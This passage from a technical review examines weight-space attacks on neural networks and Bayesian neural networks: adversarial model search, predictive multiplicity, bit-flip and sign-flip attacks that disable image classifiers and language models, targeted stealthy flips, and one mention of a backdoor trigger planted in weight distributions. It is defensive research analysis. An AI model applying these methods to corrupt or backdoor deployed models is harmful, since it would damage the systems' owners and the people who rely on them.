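The limit has little effect on their results. The term $\gamma$ is a constant, so it affects which networks qualify at the end but never the direction of a step. The experiments, however, use every network the search passes through, weighted by $\exp(-L_{\mathrm{train}}/T)$. With a mean loss, the exact likelihood would require a temperature $T$ of 1/60,000 on MNIST, but the experiments use 1/1,000. A network whose mean loss is 0.001 higher than another's therefore gets 37 per cent of the other's weight, whereas the exact likelihood would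 give it a fraction $e^{-60}$. This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/60, far below the 0.4 that SafeBayes chose in the polynomial example. The resulting score can still rank inputs from certain to uncertain, but it does not estimate $v$ under the actual posterior.

### What the search found

The first test used 63 training points in three classes and a test point some way from all of them. None of 50 independently trained networks or 1,000 dropout samples predicted one particular class for the test point. Both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the search found networks that gave this class more probability. On a dataset of two interlocking crescents, the search came closest to the uncertainty that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimated. The ensemble, the Laplace approximation and dropout were too certain in regions far from the decision boundary.

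The image experiments check whether the score is higher for inputs on which the network is likely to be wrong. For MNIST, these are pictures of clothing, Japanese characters, letters and other handwritten symbols. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they are ImageNet-O, which contains objects from none of those classes, and ImageNet-A, which contains ordinary photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, the chance that a problem image gets a higher score than a normal one:

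| Task | Reference network's own uncertainty | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Adversarial model search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST against Fashion-MNIST | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| MNIST against KMNIST | 96.6% | 95.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST against EMNIST | 88.8% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| MNIST against OMNIGLOT | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet against ImageNet-O | 62.6% | 68.0% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
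| ImageNet against ImageNet-A | 79.2% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct against wrong on ImageNet | 86.7% | 79.6% | 78.0% | 90.4% |

A Laplace approximation and a sampler based on stochastic gradients did worse on all four MNIST tasks than the reference network's own uncertainty. The search also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet from 15.9 to 9.6 per cent. But Schweighofer and colleagues tuned its learning rate and penalty schedule directly on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A, and its temperature and number of steps separately for each task, so the ImageNet figures probably overstate its performance. The MNIST gains over the ensemble are small but less affected by this problem, since tuning used only one of the four pairs of datasets.

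Each test image needs its own set of searches, which took about 4 seconds of GPU time on MNIST and 45 on ImageNet. Even when restricted to the most probable classes so that it used no more computation than dropout, the search did better than dropout on both ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A.

For ImageNet they changed only the last layer, which has 1.3 million of the network's 21.5 million weights. When the earlier layers stay fixed, the training loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so the weights that fit well form a single connected region. The search therefore cannot have found separate peaks that ordinary training misses, although finding them was the original motivation. An ensemble of ten retrained last layers scored only 56.2 per cent on ImageNet-O, as one would expect if all ten had settled close to the same solution. The search scored 75.3 per cent with the same layer,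 and the improvement must come from moving deliberately within that region. This is closer to the Gaussian attack from the second section than to a search among many peaks.

The experiments concern uncertainty in ordinary trained networks and use a posterior only for weighting. They show that weights near those of a trained network can be used to identify which of its predictions are unreliable. They do not test whether an attacker could change a prediction averaged over a Bayesian neural network's posterior.

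### Equally accurate networks that disagree

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, search for similar weights out of concern for fairness. If several networks perform equally well overall but treat one loan applicant differently, the applicant's result depends on an arbitrary choice among them. They call the set of models whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best the Rashomon set, and they call disagreement among its members on individual inputs predictive multiplicity. They use only ordinary networks, with no posterior.

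Their measure, the Rashomon capacity, treats the choice of model as a message and the predicted class as a noisy signal of it. The capacity is 2 raised to the number of bits the signal can carry. It equals 1 if all the models give the same probabilities, and the number of classes if, for each class, some model assigns the input to it with certainty. Two networks that give a class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 have a capacity of only about 1.1, so a value close to 1 does not rule out large disagreements. They prove that, for each input, some subset with no more models than there are classes has the same capacity as the whole set, so one search per class is enough.

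Each search starts from a trained network and repeatedly follows the gradient that raises the probability of one class. It stops when the test loss exceeds the original by a set tolerance, between 0.01 and 0.1, or when that probability passes 0.9. The baseline was 100 networks trained from different random starting points (50 for the CIFAR-10 photographs). The other datasets covered income, reoffending and school mathematics results. Among the inputs where predictions disagreed most, perturbing the weights found more disagreement than retraining did.

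The comparison is inexact because the two methods used different splits of the data. On the school dataset, the networks that were perturbed had an average accuracy of 70 per cent, compared with only 62 per cent for the randomly initialised ones. Still, random starting points alone produce large disagreements. In an experiment with 1,000 networks trained to predict reoffending, one defendant's predicted probability ranged from 0.27 to 0.89 among the networks with a loss below 0.685, when the best loss was 0.68. However, such cases were selected for their high capacity.

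With a loss tolerance of 0.05, switching to another of the 100 retrained networks could change the predicted class for 38 per cent of people in the reoffending data and 50 per cent in the school data. Hsu and Calmon attribute this to scores close to the decision threshold, where a tiny change reverses the class. A study of weight attacks should therefore report margins as well as changed predictions.

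*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that up to about half of the inputs can receive conflicting predictions from similarly accurate models, mainly because the models start from different random weights. On tabular data, changing the order of the training data or the dropout pattern produced more of these models but did not increase disagreement. Counting accurate weight settings therefore does not measure how much their predictions disagree.

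Searching one input and one class at a time takes a lot of computation. A test set of 10,000 images in ten classes requires 100,000 searches. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) proposes random dropout as a way to explore the Rashomon set with less computation. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in the set is generally intractable, and instead searches for models with particular properties.

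Similar accuracy is a weaker condition than similar posterior density. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the Rashomon set by the share of errors on test data, not by the loss. In the two-weight example from the first section, moving the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$ leaves the training accuracy at 89 per cent but lowers the log-likelihood by 7.6 nats, so the data are about 2,000 times less likely under the new weights.

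### Choosing a direction when the network is nonlinear

The choice of direction matters. Suppose, for example, that the training data constrain the product of two weights, $w_1w_2$, to about 4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the prior is too weak to matter. The network has $w=(2,2)$ and the chosen input has margin $w_1-1$, so the attacker needs to reduce $w_1$ to 1.

| Method | Weights reached | Product $w_1w_2$ | Fall in log-likelihood |
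|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the margin | (1, 2) | 2 | 50 nats |
| Gradient multiplied by the posterior covariance | (1, 3) | 3 | 12.5 nats |
| Direction of least curvature | (1, 3) | 3 | 12.5 nats |
| Step-by-step search with a limit on the training loss | (1, 4) | 4 | 0 |

Following the plain gradient takes the least computation, but it ignores the training data, so Hsu and Calmon stop when the loss gets too high. They also tried steps that use only the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does for images, but even changes of 0.0001 per weight usually pushed the loss over the limit. These steps change every weight by the same amount, including weights that hardly affect the chosen input but matter a lot for the training data. For the input $(2,\,0.01)$ in the two-weight logistic example, a sign step lowers both weights by the same amount, and the class flips at a Mahalanobis distance of 6.6,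 compared with 1.4 in the best direction.

Multiplying the gradient by the covariance avoids this, as the Gaussian calculation in the second section showed. Hsu and Calmon give a version for logistic regression in which each step is

$$w\leftarrow w+H^{-1}\Big[\sum_i(y_i-p_i)\,z_i+\lambda z_t\Big],\qquad H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^{\top}.$$

Here $z_i$ are the training inputs, $p_i$ are their predicted probabilities, $z_t$ is the chosen input, and $\lambda$ sets the strength and sign of the attack. The sum in brackets is zero at the fitted weights, so the first step is $\lambda H^{-1}z_t$, the most damaging direction under a Laplace approximation with a flat prior. Later steps correct for the true shape of the loss. The same formula works for the last layer of a network if $z$ stands for that layer's inputs. However, $H$ has an inverse only if the data constrain every direction in weight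 space. In the two-weight logistic example, $H$ has no inverse without the prior.

The main obstacle for large networks is the number of weights. A full covariance matrix for 1.3 million last-layer weights has about 1.7 trillion entries, and Schweighofer and colleagues could not compute a Laplace approximation even for that layer alone.

Eigenvectors of the curvature matrix show where the training loss is flat, regardless of the input being attacked. With only two weights, there is a single flat direction, so using the eigenvectors gives the same result as using the covariance. In a network with thousands of flat directions, most of them barely affect any particular prediction. The local-ensembles method of Madras and colleagues addresses this by projecting the gradient onto the subspace that the flat directions span.

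Of the four methods, only the step-by-step search follows the curved valley from $(2,2)$ to $(1,4)$. A Gaussian fitted at the starting point puts $(1,4)$ at a Mahalanobis distance of 10 and $(1,3)$ at almost zero, even though only $(1,4)$ fits the training data perfectly. However, the step-by-step search is not guaranteed to find the smallest change, and a prediction may be unsafe even if the search finds no weights that contradict it.

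### A sound test of a weight attack

A sound test must first separate the effect of a shift's direction from the effect of its distance. For each shift that a search finds, the experimenter can draw a vector of standard normal numbers, scale it to length $r$ and multiply it by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, which gives a random shift at the same Mahalanobis distance $r$. If these random shifts flip the class almost as often as the shifts found by the search, there is nothing special about the directions the search found. Many random draws are necessary, because even if 100 of them all fail to flip the class, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3 per cent.

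Shifts of equal Mahalanobis distance do not always fit the data equally well, as the valley example shows. The experimenter should therefore measure the loss on the full training set before and after every shift, including the random controls. If the Gaussian approximation were accurate, both kinds of shift would lower the log posterior by $r^2/2$, so a large difference between them is a sign that the approximation has failed. The experimenter should also report both the accuracy on held-out data and the share of predictions that changed, because new errors and newly correct predictions can cancel out in the accuracy figure.

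The data for these checks must be separate from the data that guided the search, because a test set used to decide when to stop the search cannot provide independent evidence that the network still works. Hsu and Calmon measure their loss limit on a test set that includes the input under attack. Their CIFAR-10 test sets held about 500 or 600 images. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 on one of 500 images raises the mean loss by 0.0044, nearly half of their smallest tolerance, so including the attacked input makes the attack look harder than it is.

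A test on a Bayesian neural network also needs several posterior draws. A weight shift that flips the predicted class at the posterior mean may fail on typical draws, which lie far from the mean in a large network. The experimenter should add the same shift to fresh draws, count how many change class, and check whether the averaged prediction changes too.

Neither of the two main studies set out to test attacks, and neither meets all of these conditions:

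| Condition | Schweighofer and colleagues | Hsu and Calmon |
|---|---|---|
| Random control at equal Mahalanobis distance | No, they compare with other uncertainty methods | No, they compare with retrained networks |
| Training loss before and after | Partly, through a penalty estimated on small batches | No, they limit the test loss instead |
| Held-out accuracy before and after | Partly, they describe it as similar on MNIST | Partly, they limit the test loss and give accuracy for the original networks |
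| Separate data for choosing and testing | Partly on MNIST, no on ImageNet | No |
| Same shift applied to several posterior draws | No | No |
| Effect of a shift on the averaged prediction | No, though they use the average as a reference on the crescents | No |

### Why one weight vector is weak evidence about mass

A successful search finds a weight setting that fits the data and contradicts the prediction. The posterior mass around that setting depends on both its density and how far the surrounding region extends in every direction. Suppose the posterior over 10,000 weights has two Gaussian peaks of equal height, one of them 1 per cent narrower in every direction. The narrower peak holds about $2\times10^{-44}$ times as much mass as the other. If one peak were instead 50 nats lower in log density but 1 per cent wider in every direction, it would hold about $3\times10^{21}$ times as much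 mass as the other.

The weights $\exp(-L_{\mathrm{train}}/T)$ in the adversarial model search depend only on the height of the posterior at each network, not on the width of the region around it. Importance sampling normally accounts for width by dividing by the sampling density $q(\tilde w)$, but an optimiser's steps are not random draws from a known density. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that using the intermediate networks from these steps may bias their estimate.

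A limit on the training loss can also admit weights in extremely unlikely regions. The tolerance of 0.001 in mean loss over 60,000 images lets the total loss rise by 60 nats, which under a Gaussian posterior allows a shift of 11 standard deviations. If the margin is linear and falls to zero at that distance, the search succeeds even though only about $3\times10^{-28}$ of the posterior mass misclassifies the input. This small fraction does not hinder an attacker who can write to the stored weights, because they need only one such setting, but it matters a great deal to an owner who wants to know how uncertain the prediction is.

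The best evidence that the search can find regions with appreciable posterior mass comes from the three-class problem with 63 training points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples regions in proportion to their mass, also produced networks that favoured the neglected class on this problem. Schweighofer and colleagues had no such samples to compare with for ImageNet.

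## Experiments that alter stored weights

The searches in the previous section could move any weight in a layer by any amount. But a computer stores each weight as a short string of bits, and much of the experimental work on weight attacks measures how few of those bits an attacker has to flip. Nearly all of this work uses ordinary networks rather than Bayesian ones.

### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

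Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, attacked a ResNet-18 with weights stored as 8-bit integers. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. They chose the 13 bits one at a time, using gradients to find flips that raised the loss on a small sample of images. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent. The attacker had to know the weights but not the correct labels.

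They attacked 8-bit networks because full-precision ones were too easy to break. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. If the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.05 flips, the weight becomes about $1.7\times10^{37}$. One such flip in a randomly chosen weight could make ResNet-18 useless. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), another study of single flips in ordinary networks, also challenged the belief that networks lose accuracy only gradually when their parameters change.

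Flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer weight changes its stored value by between one step, for the lowest bit, and 128 steps, for the highest. If every layer used the same step size, the random control's 100 flips would typically have a combined Euclidean length of about 520 steps, and the 13 chosen flips at most about 460. The chosen flips did far more damage without being larger overall, so the choice of weights must matter.

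### Two sign bits

Later work needed even fewer flips. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) reversed the signs of a few large weights, usually in early layers, without using training or test data. Two reversals removed 99.8 per cent of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. Ten reversals removed more than 60 per cent of the accuracy in 43 of the 48 ImageNet networks they tested. In many of these networks, reversing the signs of up to 100,000 randomly chosen weights had no consistent effect.

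They also attacked three language models and tested them on 50 mathematics questions. The results for sign flips in the first five blocks of layers were:

| Model | Original accuracy | After chosen flips | After random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 70% (27 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4% (28 flips) | 80% (100 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 0% (17 flips) | 92% (100 flips) |

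With access to every layer of Qwen3-4B, they needed only four flips to reach the same 4 per cent. The random flips reduced the number of correct answers by at most four out of 50, so the test is too small to show how much harm they did.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The two flips were in different experts, yet the model's answers turned into repeated nonsense. Galil and colleagues suspect that the corrupted values spread to later tokens. Splitting the network into experts did not contain the damage, because the experts all feed one shared computation. Posterior samples, by contrast, run separately, and only their final outputs are averaged.

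The random controls flipped the signs of more weights than the attacks did, but mostly smaller weights, since a weight chosen at random is usually small. Results for the image classifier ShuffleNetV2 help separate the effect of a weight's size from that of its position. Flipping the largest weight in the whole network removed 0.13 per cent of its accuracy, while flipping the largest in the first ten layers removed 93.9 per cent. The second weight cannot have been larger than the first, so position mattered more than size.

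Choosing flips carefully adds much less damage when they are in exponent bits. A single random exponent flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6 per cent, and a single chosen one reduced it to zero. *TreeFI* (2026) explains that the effect of a floating-point flip depends strongly on the value it corrupts. Grouping possible flips by their likely effect, instead of sampling uniformly, cut the number of trials needed to estimate average damage by a factor of up to 72.

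### Changing one prediction and preserving the rest

An owner who checks accuracy would quickly notice any of these attacks. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes them from targeted attacks, which change the predictions for specific inputs but maintain accuracy on the rest. Targeted attacks are closer to the adversarial models in the previous section.

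Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, flipped bits in the stored weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18 to make it misclassify one chosen image at a time. Their objective rewards the wrong answer on that image and penalises errors on a small set of other images, with a limit on the number of flips. The attack succeeded every time, with an average of 7.37 flips, and reduced accuracy on other images by 0.09 per cent. It changed only the last-layer weights used to compute the scores of the true class and the attacker's chosen class.

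### What the flip counts leave out

The number of bit flips needed to destroy a network is an unstable measure. Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Evaluating the Bit-Flip Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, trained the image classifiers VGG-11 and ResNet-20 five times each from different random seeds and attacked every copy five times. Lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11 per cent, just above chance, took an average of 43 to 113 flips for VGG-11, depending on the copy, and 7 to 27 for ResNet-20. Lowering it to 25 per cent took only 13 to 20 flips for VGG-11 and 4 to 12 for ResNet-20.

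Most of the VGG-11 flips, and most of the variation between its copies, therefore came after the network had become useless. Hector and colleagues argue that studies should fix the attacker's budget, or at least report several accuracy targets. They also found that a publicly released VGG-11 that failed after only 10 flips was highly unusual, because almost all its weights were close to zero except for one per layer with an absolute value near 3.

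Architecture and training settings also affect how vulnerable a network is to bit flips. In convolutional networks, flips in the early layers caused most of the damage. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST with a low learning rate, the attack put every flip in the last layer, and changing the learning rate changed the number of flips needed by about 45. A simple variant of the standard attack could be much more effective against such networks, so a defence that withstands only the standard attack may look stronger than it is.

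This variability would complicate any comparison between Bayesian and ordinary networks. If only one network of each kind were tested, a threefold difference in the number of flips could come from the random seed alone. The variability also matters for deep ensembles because their members differ in their random seeds, and an attacker could start with the member that is easiest to break.

Most of these studies simulate the flips in software and let the attacker choose any bit. In real memory, only a sparse set of cells can flip, and their locations depend on the device, so the simulations give the attacker more freedom than most real attackers have.

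Checking only the weights can underestimate the danger. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, flipped bits in the program that runs a network instead of in its weights. On real memory chips, an average of 1.4 flips reduced accuracy to chance, and the attacker needed to know only the architecture. No shift $\delta$ in weight space describes this change, and a checksum on the weights would not detect it. If a Bayesian neural network used the same altered program for every posterior draw, averaging the draws' predictions would not help.

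### How far a flip moves the weights

None of these studies reports a Mahalanobis distance, because ordinary networks have no posterior covariance. But for a Gaussian posterior the distance is easy to write down. Changing weight $i$ alone by $\delta_i$ moves the weights a distance

$$d_M=|\delta_i|\sqrt{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}=\frac{|\delta_i|}{\tau_i},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation that weight $i$ would have if all the other weights were fixed. Correlations make $\tau_i$ smaller than the weight's overall standard deviation, so they increase the distance. A sign flip changes $\theta_i$ by $-2\theta_i$, which gives a distance of $2|\theta_i|/\tau_i$. For a weight of 0.5 with $\tau_i=0.05$, the distance is 20.

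Galil and colleagues approximate the rise in loss from a sign flip as $2\theta_i^2H_{ii}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. If $H$ is instead the Hessian of the negative log posterior, this expression equals $d_M^2/2$ under the Laplace approximation. The flips ranked as most damaging are therefore those that move the weights furthest from the posterior mean, as measured by $d_M$. The Gaussian attack in the second section instead maximizes the fall in one margin per unit of distance.

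In the two-weight neuron, reversing the sign of the first weight moves the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,1)$, a distance of 6.8. The classifier then misclassifies the input $(2,0)$, but a shift of only 1.38 in the most efficient direction would bring that input to the decision boundary. The reversal also reduces the score of every training point to zero, so the classifier can no longer classify any of them.

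As a rough calculation, suppose an attack on ResNet-18 raised the mean loss by 1 nat over ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. The log-likelihood would fall by 1.2 million nats. The log density of a Gaussian posterior falls by the same amount about 1,550 standard deviations from its mean. A typical draw of all 11.6 million weights would lie even further from the mean, at about 3,400 standard deviations, but its component in any one fixed direction would usually be only about 1 standard deviation.

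Even the stealthy attack by Bai and colleagues may not be small by this measure. If its 0.09 per cent loss of accuracy also applied to the training images, the attack would cause about 1,100 new errors. At 1 nat per error, the equivalent distance would be about 47.

Bit flips and small Mahalanobis shifts also require different kinds of access. A few flips make large changes to a few weights, whereas the most damaging small shift makes tiny changes to many. An attacker therefore needs broader access to make that shift, such as the ability to rewrite the whole model file rather than flip a handful of bits.

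### Faults in Bayesian neural networks

The abbreviation "BNN" is easy to misread in this literature because it can mean either a binary or a Bayesian neural network. *X-Fault* (2022) finds that even low fault rates sharply reduce the accuracy of a BNN, but its network is binary, meaning that each weight takes one of two values. *Spatial-SpinDrop* (2023) describes a network that is both binary and Bayesian, with dropout as the approximate posterior. *Few-Shot Testing* (2024) uses what it calls a Bayesian test vector to examine ordinary, non-Bayesian networks for hardware faults.

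The studies that do use Bayesian neural networks mostly deal with random hardware imperfections. In *Bringing uncertainty quantification to the extreme-edge with memristor-based Bayesian neural networks* (2023), Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues built a two-layer variational network that distinguishes nine classes of irregular heartbeat. They stored it in 75 arrays of 1,024 memristors, components that hold a value as electrical resistance. They programmed the network once for each of many posterior samples, and imprecise programming supplied the randomness.

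The spread of a memristor's values depends on their average, so a single memristor cannot represent every Gaussian. Bonnet and colleagues therefore stored each weight as the difference between the values of two memristors, and added a term to the training loss that kept the weight distributions within what the hardware could produce. The network classified heartbeats accurately and estimated its uncertainty. The stored values drift over time, but the team found that this changed the range of available distributions only slightly.

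Gao, Xie and Wei (2023), in *A Design Methodology for Fault-Tolerant Neuromorphic Computing Using Bayesian Neural Network*, trained variational networks for memristors whose errors multiply each weight by a random positive factor:

$$w=\mu\,e^{\sigma\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,1).$$

They tested three kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training with this distribution made the networks more tolerant of manufacturing variation and noise. However, multiplying a weight by a positive factor cannot change its sign, so these results are little evidence of tolerance to the sign flips that did so much damage in ordinary networks. *Variation-Resilient FeFET-Based In-Memory Computing Leveraging Probabilistic Deep Learning* (2023) takes a similar approach with ferroelectric transistors, including their measured variation in variational training.

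*Scale-Dropout* (2023) comes closest to testing a fault in the stored spread of a posterior. It allowed hardware variation to change each neuron's dropout probability by up to 10 per cent in networks that use dropout for approximate Bayesian inference. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.13 per cent for ResNet-18 and fell by 0.19 per cent for VGG. However, an attacker could make larger changes than these random ones, and measuring accuracy would not reveal a change that affected only confidence.

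In *Backdoor Attacks on Bayesian Neural Networks using Reverse Distribution*, Pan and Mishra (2022) altered a network's weight distributions so that inputs containing a hidden trigger would produce wrong predictions.

### What averaging would do to a corrupted weight

The experiments on ordinary networks apply most directly to a posterior with a shared mean. Suppose one weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and an attacker reverses the sign of the mean. The probability that a later draw has the original sign is below $10^{-22}$, so taking more draws would not restore that sign. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 16 per cent of draws would have the original sign, but the training data would then have barely determined the sign before the attack.

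*The Logarithmic Memristor-Based Bayesian Machine* (2024) reports a comparable effect in a device that performs Bayesian inference without a neural network. The device reads its memory once per input and then computes with random bits. Its accuracy held up well under random memory errors, but the paper notes that the random computation does not smooth out these errors, because each one affects the entire calculation.

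Monte Carlo dropout also shares one set of stored weights among all its samples. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) summarises earlier findings that dropout layers do not prevent the huge spikes in weights that bit flips cause. At test time, dropout would remove the corrupted weight from some samples. If it does so in 20 per cent of them, and the rest predict the wrong class with near certainty, the averaged probability of the correct class is at most about 0.2.

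Separately stored samples offer more protection, because corrupting one of $K$ networks changes the averaged probability by at most $1/K$, however large the corrupted weight is. This limit does not hold if the system averages raw scores instead of probabilities, because one network with enormous scores can then determine the result. An overflow can also produce an invalid number, which makes the whole average invalid unless the software discards it.

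The protection is also limited because a few bit flips can ruin a network. In the ten-sample example from the first section, an attacker had to alter at least four samples. If each takes two flips, as ResNet-50 did, eight flips might be enough.

The effect of altering a stored variance depends on how the file represents it. Gao and colleagues compute the standard deviation from a parameter $\rho$ as $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$. If $\rho=-3$, $\sigma$ is 0.049 and a typical draw changes a weight by about 5 per cent. Reversing the sign of $\rho$ raises $\sigma$ to 3.05, so a typical draw multiplies or divides the weight by about 21. If the file stored $\sigma$ itself, reversing its sign would have no effect, because the random draw $\varepsilon$ is symmetric around zero.

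Protecting the stored numbers by conventional means could do more than averaging. When Galil and colleagues shielded about 1 per cent of the weights in ResNet-50, the average relative loss of accuracy from up to ten flips chosen by the 2019 method fell from 94 to 1 per cent. In MobileNet-V2, the loss fell only from 99.9 to 44 per cent. The obvious numbers to shield in a variational network are the largest means and any variance parameters like $\rho$, but this would need testing.

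### The missing experiments

Direct adversarial tests on Bayesian neural networks are rare. No published experiment appears to have done any of the following:

- Flip chosen bits in the stored means and measure the averaged prediction, with ordinary networks of the same design for comparison and several training seeds for each.
- Corrupt the stored variances on purpose and measure calibration as well as accuracy.
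- Allow an attacker the same number of flips against a shared Gaussian and against a set of separately stored samples.
- Shift the means of a trained network by a small, stated Mahalanobis distance in the most damaging direction, and compare the result with random shifts of the same distance.

The last experiment needs no special hardware, because a researcher could run it by editing the saved means of a small variational network. It would test whether the Gaussian formula predicts the shift at which the averaged prediction changes.

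## Measuring how much of the posterior gives the wrong answer

An owner who wants to know how far to trust a prediction needs to know how much posterior mass gives the wrong class before anyone interferes. For an input $x$, this is

$$q(x)=\Pr_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big(w\text{ misclassifies }x\big),$$

the chance that a single network drawn from the posterior gets $x$ wrong. Averaged over test inputs, $q(x)$ equals the average error rate of single draws, because both count the same pairs of networks and inputs.

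Researchers have sampled networks from the posterior and examined their predictions. They have also estimated the volumes of the regions in weight space that contain good and bad networks. None of this work was intended to study weight attacks.

### Sampling a posterior with 512 processors

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer residual network. They used 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, and every step needed a gradient over all of them. Each new sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three independent chains from different random starting weights, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The resulting 720 networks took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 passes for an ordinary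 network.

The table gives their accuracy on ordinary test images and on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as added noise:

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.64% | 70.91% |
| One ordinary network | 83.44% | 71.04% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 76.99% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% |

The corruptions are random and affect inputs, so the right-hand column does not measure robustness to an attacker of either kind. But Izmailov and colleagues explain the results in terms of the weights. Samples from the posterior fit the training data less well than a trained network does, as expected for samples far from the mode. Averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on corrupted ones. In a smaller experiment on MNIST with very heavy noise, an ordinary network was right about 60 per cent of the time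 and a single posterior sample only about 20 per cent, so the average of $q(x)$ on those images was about 80 per cent.

### Checking whether the chains agree

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the exact posterior only if it runs for long enough. The usual check is a statistic called $\hat R$, which compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. Take any number that depends on the weights, such as one weight or one predicted probability. Let $W$ be its average variance within a chain and $V$ the variance of the chains' means. For $M$ long chains, the version that Izmailov and colleagues use is approximately

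$$\hat R\approx1+\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{V}{W}.$$

$\hat R$ is close to 1 if all the chains explore the same distribution, because their means agree. It rises if each chain is stuck in its own region and the means differ. For three chains whose means are as spread out as the draws within each chain, $\hat R$ is 2.3.

They calculated $\hat R$ for the predicted class probabilities on test inputs (function space) and for each weight (weight space). In function space, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91 per cent of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on a set of film reviews. In weight space, most values were also small, but some were large enough to show that the chains were sampling from different distributions.

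A limit of 1.1 is fairly loose. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives 1.01 as a common threshold for a refined version of the statistic, and includes an example where the older version equals 1 but a version that splits each chain in half equals 1.56. The refined version also takes a square root, so 1.1 would be about 1.05 on its scale. One chain's averaged prediction gave a different class from that of the other two on 6 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, which is a more direct sign of imperfect sampling.

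Even a perfect $\hat R$ would not prove convergence, because it cannot detect a region that every chain has missed. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (2026) gives an example in which the chains pass the standard checks after 20,000 steps each, even though they all missed one of the distribution's peaks. It also proves that no finite set of such checks can certify convergence, however many chains one runs. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that undiscovered regions could in theory hold most of the posterior mass.

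### Do the chains overweight small regions?

A more specific objection, based on the large $\hat R$ values in weight space, is that the samples may over-represent small regions whose functions generalise badly. Simple functions that generalise well may occupy far larger regions of weight space than complicated ones that don't, and the chains can all spend too little time in those large regions even when their predictions are equally varied. Counting errors among the samples would then overestimate $q(x)$.

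This objection would explain only the results on corrupted images, where the sampled networks generalised worse than conventionally trained networks. On ordinary test images, they beat both the single network and the deep ensemble.

The objection also depends on how the chains move. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accepts or rejects each step so that a chain moving freely between two regions spends time in each in proportion to its posterior mass, which means that frequent jumps do not favour small regions. The risk is that chains hardly ever cross between regions, so their starting weights determine which ones they sample. This is quite possible with 240 samples per chain, and Izmailov and colleagues think a chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks.

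Chains can differ in their weights and still give the same predictions. If two chains reach the same network but with two hidden units swapped, $\hat R$ is large for the weights of those units and exactly 1 for every prediction. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern of good diagnostics for outputs and weaker ones for weights, in a regression problem with at most 500 training points. Adjustments that improved the weight-space diagnostics did not appreciably change the predictions. This is only mild evidence for the 2021 results, because its networks were much smaller.

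Small $\hat R$ values in weight space are also weak evidence that the chains have mixed. For most weights, the sampled standard deviation was close to that of the prior, which suggests that the data barely constrain them. Such weights will have a small $\hat R$ even if the chains are in different regions.

So the objection identifies a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that the sampled regions are small. Finding out would require measuring them.

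### Networks that fit the training data and fail the test

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, compared the regions around good and bad networks. To build a bad one, they trained an ordinary network to be right on the training set $D_t$ and wrong on a second set $D_p$ of correctly labelled examples from the same source:

$$L(w)=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{D_t}-\log p_w(y\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p}-\log\big(1-p_w(y\mid x)\big).$$

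The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this "poisoned" loss rewards mistakes. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, a normally trained ResNet-18 got 97.1 per cent of test images right and a poisoned one got 28.2 per cent. Both started from the same weights and got every training image right.

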